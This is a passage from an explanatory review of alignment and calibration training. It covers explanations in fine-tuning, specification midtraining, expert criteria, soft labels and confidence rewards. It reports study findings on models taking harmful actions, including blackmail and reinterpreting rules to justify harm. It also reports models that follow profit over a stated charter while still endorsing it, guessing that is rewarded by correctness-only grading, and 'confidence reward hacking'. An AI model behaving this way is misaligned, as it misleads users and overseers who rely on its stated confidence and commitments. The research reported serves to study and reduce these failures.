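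This is strong evidence that the second set of responses was better, but weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. The instruction also asked for honesty and respect for rules, so it could have changed what the model did as well as what it explained. A cleaner test would be to train on the better responses with the reasons deleted, but the researchers don't report one. They did rule out the number of examples as the cause, since cutting the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each gave similar results.

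In another dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate of harmful actions to about 1%, which took 85 million tokens with the test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behavior. Training it to explain a choice to someone else apparently carried over to situations where it had to act.

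The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing this dataset, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Both versions gave advice on the same sort of dilemma, so including an explanation isn't enough.

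### Documents that explain the rules

Developers can also explain the intended behavior before they demonstrate it. They write a specification of how the model should behave and generate many documents that discuss it. They then train the model on these documents between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show the effect with a toy example. They trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese data fitted both explanations, much as the change from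 750 to 500 fits several rules about doses, and the documents determined which explanation the model learned.

The method also worked on dilemmas like those at Anthropic. Using documents before fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on responses that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

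Li and colleagues then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed subrules of about the same length as the reasons. Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful actions, so part of the benefit of reasons may come from the added detail. Reasons did more to stop the model from reinterpreting a rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules.

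Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

These results depend heavily on the examples that follow the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. A charter specifies which crew should get each job, regardless of price. The researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first cut that rate to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and endorsed it as often as before.

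Rules that appeared only in the documents also had a limited effect. For two such rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53%, and the gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. Most of these results come from a single training run in an artificial setting, but the drop from 90% to 13% is too large to dismiss. Tired doctors will sign a few notes that break a hospital's dosing policy, and the drop suggests that those notes could remove much of the policy's effect even if it is well explained.

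Researchers disagree about whether the effects of such documents survive later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that they did. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects tended to disappear once a model was trained to reason. Both findings could be right, because the reinforcement learning at Anthropic targeted harmful behavior and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas training in mathematics or code would not necessarily do so.

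Training can also produce broad improvement without explanations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial behavior in realistic scenarios. They report that this improved results on seven of ten evaluations unlike the training data, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conditions improved none of them significantly.

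### Storing reasons outside the model

The reasons in these experiments came from models, but *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used reasons written by people to correct models that answer questions about images. When the model gets an answer wrong, the user supplies the right answer and a few factual statements that lead to it. ReasonEdit stores these in a searchable list, indexed by the question and the relevant part of the image. For each new question, it adds the closest entries to the model's input, or adds nothing if no entry is close enough, without changing the model's weights.

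The researchers tested what the answers and the reasons each contribute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What ReasonEdit stored | The corrected question | Questions about the facts in the reason | The same question about a new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 61 | 67 |
| Reasons only | 76 | 84 | 78 |

The new images in the last column contained the same facts that the model had failed to recognize. The answer worked best for repairing the original case, and the reason worked best for related cases. This is among the most direct evidence that human reasons can extend a correction beyond the case that prompted it. It also supports recording the answer and the reason together.

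ReasonEdit still worked well with irrelevant material. Adding random sentences to the reasons made little difference, and replacing half of the real statements with random ones lowered the score on related facts from 87% to 77% in one model, InstructBLIP. But random sentences are easy to handle, because the search will rarely retrieve them. It would retrieve a plausible but false reason for the questions where that reason could do harm, and ReasonEdit didn't test any reasons of this kind.

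### Nine experts and their criteria

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against asking experts to explain themselves. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. They scored six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality, and their reasons for the scores they gave a few example proposals.

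The researchers then tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's scores. They used a model editor called AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to insert knowledge while disturbing the rest as little as possible. They inserted a few of the expert's scored examples and information from the questionnaire, whereas most work on such editors concerns facts. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

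The table gives accuracy in percent, then the change in percentage points when the researchers added more of the questionnaire to the background information.

| Expert | Unedited model | Edited with background | Adding criteria | Adding criteria and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
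| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |
| Average | 16.1 | 29.4 | −3.2 | −5.1 |

Adding criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. If criteria made no real difference, a split at least this uneven among the eight experts whose accuracy changed would occur about 7% of the time. Some of the drops are tiny, and expert F's could be due to one or two predictions. So the study gives fairly good evidence that the criteria didn't help, and weaker evidence that they did harm. Even with the criteria, the edited model was on average much more accurate than the unedited one.

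### Why the criteria didn't help

Lin and colleagues suggest that much of what the experts know is tacit, meaning that they use it but can't put it into words. The scores by quality seem to fit this explanation. The edited model was right about 35% of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time on competitive advantage, need and innovativeness, which depend more on outside knowledge and values. However, the researchers class market size as subjective when they introduce the data and as largely settled by the text when they explain the results, which weakens this evidence. They also don't report how adding criteria affected each quality. If the experts' knowledge is tacit, the criteria would most likely help with technical validity but not with innovativeness.

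Tacit knowledge explains why criteria might add little, but not why they would lower accuracy. For accuracy to fall, the model would have to rely too much on the part of the expert's knowledge that the expert could express. This is possible, and ReCouPLe's stricter version has the same weakness when a reason is incomplete.

A second possibility is that the experts unintentionally made up their criteria. They wrote them after scoring, and people often construct sensible reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Their standards may also have changed after scoring. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had shifted by one point. The study doesn't give the number of proposals, and the percentages would fit as few as eight scores, so the figure is very rough. If it is close to right, an expert's later scores would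 match the earlier ones only a little more often than the edited model's 29%, and no method could do very well against such an unstable target. But unstable scores hurt the model with or without criteria, so they can explain the drop only if the criteria describe a standard that the experts weren't using when they scored.

The training method is more likely to be the cause than Lin and colleagues suggest. They tested criteria only with AlphaEdit, not with ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 33% without them and did much better for some experts. AlphaEdit makes small changes to stored knowledge, which may be a poor way to teach a style of judgment, and a longer text gives it more to insert. Small models may also be bad at using criteria, as they were at using critiques.

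Qiu and colleagues' experiments provide a test of this. They gave the same human reasons to older methods that change a model's weights, and measured how often each of four models then got the corrected questions right. With plain fine-tuning, adding reasons raised accuracy in all four models on one dataset, for example from 69% to 78% in Qwen3-VL-4B. With BalancEdit, an editor that confines each change to similar questions, adding reasons lowered accuracy in three of the four, including a fall from 73% to 46% in Qwen3-VL-4B. The reasons were identical, so a drop in accuracy after adding reasons can come entirely from the method. The nine-expert result involved a different editor, AlphaEdit, and a different task, scoring business plans rather than answering questions about photographs. Even so, the difference between methods here is enough to make that result a poor guide to what fine-tuning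 on criteria would do.

It may also matter whether an explanation covers a single case or the expert's general approach. "The discharge dose has to match the medication chart" explains one edit, and anyone can check it against that edit. "I give high scores to proposals with a clear market" describes how the expert scores in general, and may be wrong about many particular scores. The successful explanations in text correction and in ReasonEdit each concerned a single case, as did the step-aligned critiques in self-distillation.

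This distinction can't explain all the results. Adding the experts' reasons for particular proposals didn't fix the poor result, and for six of the nine, accuracy was lower with criteria and reasons than with criteria alone. The researchers didn't test the reasons without the criteria, so the reasons might have worked better alone. Specifications are a more serious problem for the distinction, because they are general descriptions yet can help a great deal.

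The difference is probably that developers choose or write the demonstrations to fit the specification, while nobody made the experts' scores fit their criteria. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the charter, Baines and colleagues' model mostly stopped following it. If many of an expert's scores don't match their stated criteria, the model sees a much higher proportion of contradictions. This mismatch and an unsuitable training method together seem more likely than tacit knowledge to explain the nine-expert result. An experiment could settle this by collecting criteria from the same experts before and after scoring, and testing both fine-tuning and editing, but nobody has run it.

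Language models also often fail to follow the principles they state, according to *Self-CTRL* (2026). In that paper, training a model to write explanations that predict its own behavior produced rules that better matched which requests it refused. A hospital can't retrain its doctors this way, but it can apply the same check before training a model on a doctor's general rule. It can test whether the rule predicts the doctor's past edits and ask the doctor about the cases where it doesn't.

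## Recording how sure the expert is

A doctor may follow a rule consistently and still be surer of some edits than others. Recording a number with each edit could capture this, but several numbers might seem to fit.

### Confidence, strength and disagreement

| Quantity | Meaning | Example from the discharge note | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely one doctor thinks it is that the edited wording is better | 80% for "probable pneumonia" | A label between 0 and 1, or a weight on the pair |
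| Strength | How much better one doctor thinks the edited wording is | Fixing the dose matters far more than removing the bullets | A larger gap in score |
| Disagreement | How far doctors differ in their choices | Seven of ten prefer prose | A label between 0 and 1, or a separate prediction for each doctor |

How much experts agree, how sure each expert is, and how much they think the choice matters can vary independently. For example, ten doctors can split seven to three over a layout even though each is certain of their own choice, and all ten may think the layout hardly matters.

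### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the verdict with a probability, q. If d is the edited note's score minus the draft's, and σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the edited note wins, the loss is:

−q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, which means d = log(q / (1 − q)). If a doctor is 80% sure, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. An ordinary hard label sets q to 1, which makes the slope negative at every gap, so a larger gap always lowers the loss.

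| Gap in score | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a soft label of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.20 |

Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that real reward models usually keep the gap finite even with hard labels, because neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar texts. But the size of the gap then depends on the network and the other training pairs, not on anything the doctor said about this pair.

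Confidence can also multiply the ordinary loss as a weight. A weight doesn't set a target for the gap, so it matters mainly when verdicts conflict. If one doctor prefers the edited wording with a weight of 0.9 and another prefers the draft with a weight of 0.3, the loss is lowest when the model gives the edited wording a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% chance of being preferred.

A cruder option is to discard the doubtful pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labeled preference pairs for training a larger one. Training on only the 30% of pairs with the small model's highest confidence gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all its labels and 65.7% for human labels. However, this confidence came from a model. A hospital that discarded the edits its doctors were unsure about would lose many of the hard cases.

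### Learning strength from an order

A reward model can choose correctly in every training pair and still get the gaps wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, also called ResponseRank, tries to learn the right gaps without knowing their size:

1. Group comparisons in which a signal of strength should mean the same thing, such as all those by one annotator.
2. Within each group, sort the comparisons from strongest to weakest preference.
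3. Add a placeholder with a gap of zero at the end of the list.
4. Train the reward model so that its gaps reproduce this order.

Suppose one doctor's list has the dose first and the layout second, with gaps d₁ and d₂. The probability of this order is:

P = exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1) × exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1)

Gaps of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.62, while gaps of 2 and 2 give 0.41, so training favors the unequal gaps. But plain Bradley-Terry training favors the equal gaps, because their total loss is 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the unequal gaps. The two methods are identical when the list has only one comparison.

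The researchers tested several signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Every reward model learned from one randomly chosen verdict per pair, and the signal determined only the order of the training pairs. The table gives scores on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, averaged over 30 runs.

| Signal of strength | Score |
|---|---|
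| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time, with faster meaning stronger | 47.2 |
| Annotator's own statement, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Ordering the comparisons by response time worked no better than a random order. The annotators also had to write justifications, and longer texts took longer to judge, so response time was probably a poor measure of their preferences. The gain from using stated preference strength wasn't statistically significant. A third of the comparisons couldn't be paired with one that had a different label from the same annotator, so they added nothing to the order.

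Agreement worked best, and matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four annotations per pair, while the baseline needs one. Labeling 70% as many pairs would therefore take 2.8 times as many annotations, so using agreement reduces the work only if those annotations already exist.

Kaufmann and colleagues also used the agreement score directly as a soft label. This gained only 0.5 points, and a variant based on the average opinion lost 0.4. Neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that soft labels are hard to use effectively. One likely reason is that a soft label needs an accurate value, whereas a ranking needs only the correct order. The agreement score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. Four slight preferences for the same answer therefore give a label of 75%, and so does a three-to-one split among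 clear preferences. Training aims for a gap of 1.10 in both cases, even though only the first group agreed on which answer was better.

### Separating disagreement from quality

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trace this confusion to the Bradley-Terry formula, which can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a spread s:

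P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If 80% of people prefer A, the means could differ by 0.84 with a combined spread of 1, or by 8.4 with a combined spread of 10, and we can't tell which from comparisons alone.

Rating each answer as bad, normal or good lets us estimate both its mean score and the spread of its scores. Suppose "normal" starts at −1 on the score scale and "good" at 1. If 84% of people rate an answer at least normal and 16% rate it good, its mean score is 0 and the spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

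With ratings, the accuracy of a model trained on MultiPref rose from 73.2% to as much as 82.1% on the original RewardBench. But the ratings came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models, so part of the gain may come from those models' existing ability to recognize good answers.

The same study compared soft labels, based on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, with majority-vote labels in plain Bradley-Terry training. On MultiPref, soft labels gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but higher accuracy on a second benchmark (59.3% against 57.1%). On another dataset, HelpSteer3, soft labels did slightly better on both benchmarks. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that soft labels don't reliably make reward models more accurate.

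### Asking for yes, no or unsure

The evidence for soft labels is better in image recognition, though the task is much simpler. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 crowd workers about images of digits. For each image, a worker answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. A "yes" counts as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, and the worker's scores for each image are scaled to add up to 1.

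If one worker answers "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1, that worker's label is 67% for 7 and 33% for 1. If five others see only a 7, the average is 94% for 7 and 6% for 1.

One set of images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the other set, a program blended pairs of digits and a model supplied labels that were already probabilities. The new annotations changed the most likely digit for about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the blended ones, so better labels could raise accuracy even without information about uncertainty. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained on the majority digit alone. The table gives results for LeNet, the most capable of their three small networks.

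| Test images | Measure | Original labels | New majority digit | New soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, workers agreed | Accuracy | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| Handwritten, workers disagreed | Accuracy | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Blended, workers agreed | Accuracy | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Blended, workers disagreed | Accuracy | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| Handwritten, workers disagreed | Distance from human labels (KL) | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
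| Blended, workers disagreed | Distance from human labels (KL) | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Soft labels added 1.6 to 4.4 points of accuracy beyond what relabeling achieved. They had a larger effect on the network's probabilities, which came much closer to the workers' on disputed images. Pavlovic and colleagues call this closer match better calibration, but it measures agreement with people, who could all be unsure of an easy image or sure of a wrong answer. The model-made labels for the blended images were a poor substitute for human uncertainty.

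### Estimating reliability from the labels

Some people's labels deserve more trust than others', whatever confidence they state. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability without an answer key, using only the labels and a record of who gave them. Their method, REALM, fine-tunes a language model to choose among K options. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

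P(annotator i gives label y) = βᵢ · P_model(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

The reliability βᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

Suppose a question has four options and the model gives option B a 5% chance, but two annotators choose B.

| | Reliable annotator (β = 0.9) | Unreliable annotator (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
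| Contribution of the model's prediction | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| Contribution of guessing | 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 | 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 |
| Probability of choosing B | 0.070 | 0.230 |
| Prediction's share of that probability | 64% | 2% |

The last row shows how strongly each label pulls the model toward B, as a share of its pull in ordinary fine-tuning. The reliable annotator's label pulls about 30 times as hard as the other annotator's. Both labels also lower the annotators' estimated reliability, because the model gives B a probability below the 25% expected from guessing.

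The researchers tested REALM on three datasets labeled by real crowd workers, deliberately combining the best and worst workers. It beat the strongest alternative in all 12 settings, by 2.9 points on average. When each Wikipedia comment had a single label marking whether it was a personal attack, accuracy rose from 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.4% with REALM. But REALM made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, labeled by trained raters of similar quality. A hospital's doctors are probably more like those raters than the mixed crowds.

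In simulations, REALM ranked annotators correctly, but Ghiasvand and colleagues describe its estimates (β) for middling annotators as less sharp. Part of the apparent error comes from comparing β with accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. An annotator who is right half the time when choosing among four options should have a β of (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33, which matches REALM's estimate on one benchmark. On some other benchmarks, the estimates were far off even after allowing for guessing.

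REALM's reliability estimates are weak when there are only two options, as in accept-or-reject feedback. An annotator who was right 90% of the time received a β as low as 0.28, when the formula implies 0.80. REALM needs a fixed list of options, so it can't learn from an edited note. It assigns each person one reliability per task, although a doctor may know antibiotics well and heart drugs less well. It also bases its reliability estimates partly on the model's predictions, so a specialist who is right about something the model has wrong could lose influence.

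### How far to trust a stated percentage

Pavlovic and colleagues avoided percentages because psychology research has found that people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates. In one study they cite, people showed little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they had to give numerical ranges. Whether an edit improves a draft is a two-choice question, so doctors may show little overconfidence when answering it, but this research didn't test doctors judging edits.

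Overconfidence matters most near certainty. If a doctor says 95% but is right 80% of the time, the soft label sets a gap of 2.94 instead of 1.39. A hospital could avoid this by recording only "sure" or "unsure" and working out the percentages from past cases. If 65% of the edits marked "unsure" turned out to be right, their soft label would be 65%. With 100 checked edits, that figure would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. This method needs edits that can be checked, such as a dose compared against the chart or a diagnosis settled by later tests, so it doesn't work for prose, which has no right answer.

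Asking for confidence takes one extra click per edit, but measuring disagreement requires more experts. Pavlovic and colleagues found that about six annotations per image were enough, compared with 50 in earlier work. Their workers spent roughly 12 seconds on each image, while a second doctor would have to read both the chart and the note. A hospital could seek second opinions only on edits marked "unsure" and on a small sample of the others to catch confident mistakes.

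### When to keep disagreement

If doctors disagree about the dose written on a chart, at least one of them is wrong, and a majority vote or a reliability estimate is a sensible way to settle it. But a split over a blurred X-ray is informative, and training on a soft label that records the split can teach the model to hedge where a majority vote would teach it to be certain.

Averaging experts' labels works badly when they differ in taste. If seven of ten doctors prefer prose, a soft label gives prose a gap of 0.85 for everyone, including the three who want bullets. REALM could treat those three as unreliable. Keeping each doctor's labels separate avoids both problems. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite 2022 work in which predicting each annotator's label separately worked better than training on the majority vote.

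Recording each doctor's identity and confidence helps to explain why doctors disagree. If most doctors mark an edit "unsure", the evidence is probably ambiguous. If they are all sure but still disagree, they probably differ in taste or in the criteria they apply. A doctor who is sure but often wrong on edits that can be checked is unreliable.

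## Training a model to state how sure it is

When the doctor changed "pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia", she corrected how certain the draft sounded. A model that stated its certainty accurately would need fewer such edits. But reinforcement learning for question answering usually rewards only correct answers, which discourages models from expressing doubt.

### Why grading only correctness rewards guessing

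If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever the guess has some chance of being right. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column of the table uses a different rule, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

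| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Judged by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it makes almost three times as many errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use this all-or-nothing grading. Developers who choose models by benchmark score will therefore tend to choose ones that guess. The classic remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is above L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile when p is above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and one of 9 above 90%.

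Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did this on SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9. Each would have scored higher by never answering, so telling the models the penalty wasn't enough to stop them from guessing too often.

A correctness reward also gives an answer the same score whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that, as a result, nothing in the reward lowers the model's stated confidence in a wrong answer.

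### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how much a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins, often ten, by stated confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The calibration error is:

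0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In the example, the score is 0.245.

A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example is right 65% of the time. If it stated 65% for every answer, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant 65% gives 0.50, the same as chance, while the original confidences give 0.55.

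*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a model to predict whether it would succeed at multi-step tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. But only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, so the model had mostly learned that success was rare. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose by only 0.05 to 0.10 early in the tasks.

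### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is best, on average, when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the average squared error is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p.

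Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this error from the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = a − (q − a)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The table shows the result for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

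| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The average reward is highest when the model states 0.6. If the stated confidence equals p, the chance of being right, the average reward is p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An alternative answer with a 30% chance of being right would get an average reward of only 0.09. So in theory, the penalty for miscalibration doesn't reduce accuracy.

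### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question, so that the model should be much less sure of some answers than others. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed its uncertainty, and then stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

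The main baseline was training on correctness alone. Another baseline added a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
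| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, accuracy and calibration error added up to 1 on both kinds of task and AUROC was at chance, as we would expect if the model stated about 100% confidence every time. Calibration error on HotpotQA still fell, because accuracy rose toward the model's stated confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

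RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of that gain could come from stating the model's average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Always stating 62% would give a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training and 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to tell which of its answers were more likely to be correct. On unfamiliar tasks, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and the model's confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

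RLCR's reward improved calibration more than written discussion of uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, asking the model rewarded only for correctness to discuss its uncertainty reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the discussion.

The results were less favorable when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems. RLCR reduced calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%, but the baseline with a second model did equally well and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy also fell, from 52.5% to 50.9%. Fine-tuning the model on examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR reduced the error further, to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%.

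In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained their own models with RLCR and found a larger loss of accuracy. On a set of mathematics benchmarks that included competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with correctness-only training, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 52.1% and 59.5%. They were comparing RLCR with their own method, which also trains the model to state its confidence in its reasoning, so they had less reason to tune RLCR carefully. Still, a loss of seven points is hard to dismiss. The proof that RLCR does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible model under the reward, and training may stop well short of that.

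One obstacle is that reinforcement learning trains a model only on what it happens to write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises this problem for stated confidence. If a model states 95% in every attempt at a question, training provides no evidence that 60% would have received a higher reward.

Supervised fine-tuning can avoid this. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability that the model gives to each percentage from 0 to 100 just after its answer. Writing πᵢ for the probability of stating i%, the loss is:

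Σᵢ πᵢ · (a − i/100)²

This method scores all the percentages at once, without the model having to state them, and requires only a record of which answers were right. The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

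A Brier penalty on each answer may not be necessary. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with rewards that depend on the model's confidence across many questions, and reports that removing the penalty made little difference or helped.

### How a badly built score rewards wrong answers

If developers use the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correctness, an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 at 60%. A nonsense answer stated with zero confidence earns 0, because it is certain to be wrong. The model therefore earns more by giving a wrong answer unless it is completely sure of a right one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards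 prevent it.

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward never favors wrong answers or dishonest confidence exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c for every c between 0 and 1, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. This makes the expected reward level off where the stated confidence equals the true probability.
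2. This ratio is never positive. Higher confidence then never reduces the reward for a right answer or increases the reward for a wrong one. If the ratio is always negative, honest confidence is strictly better than any other.
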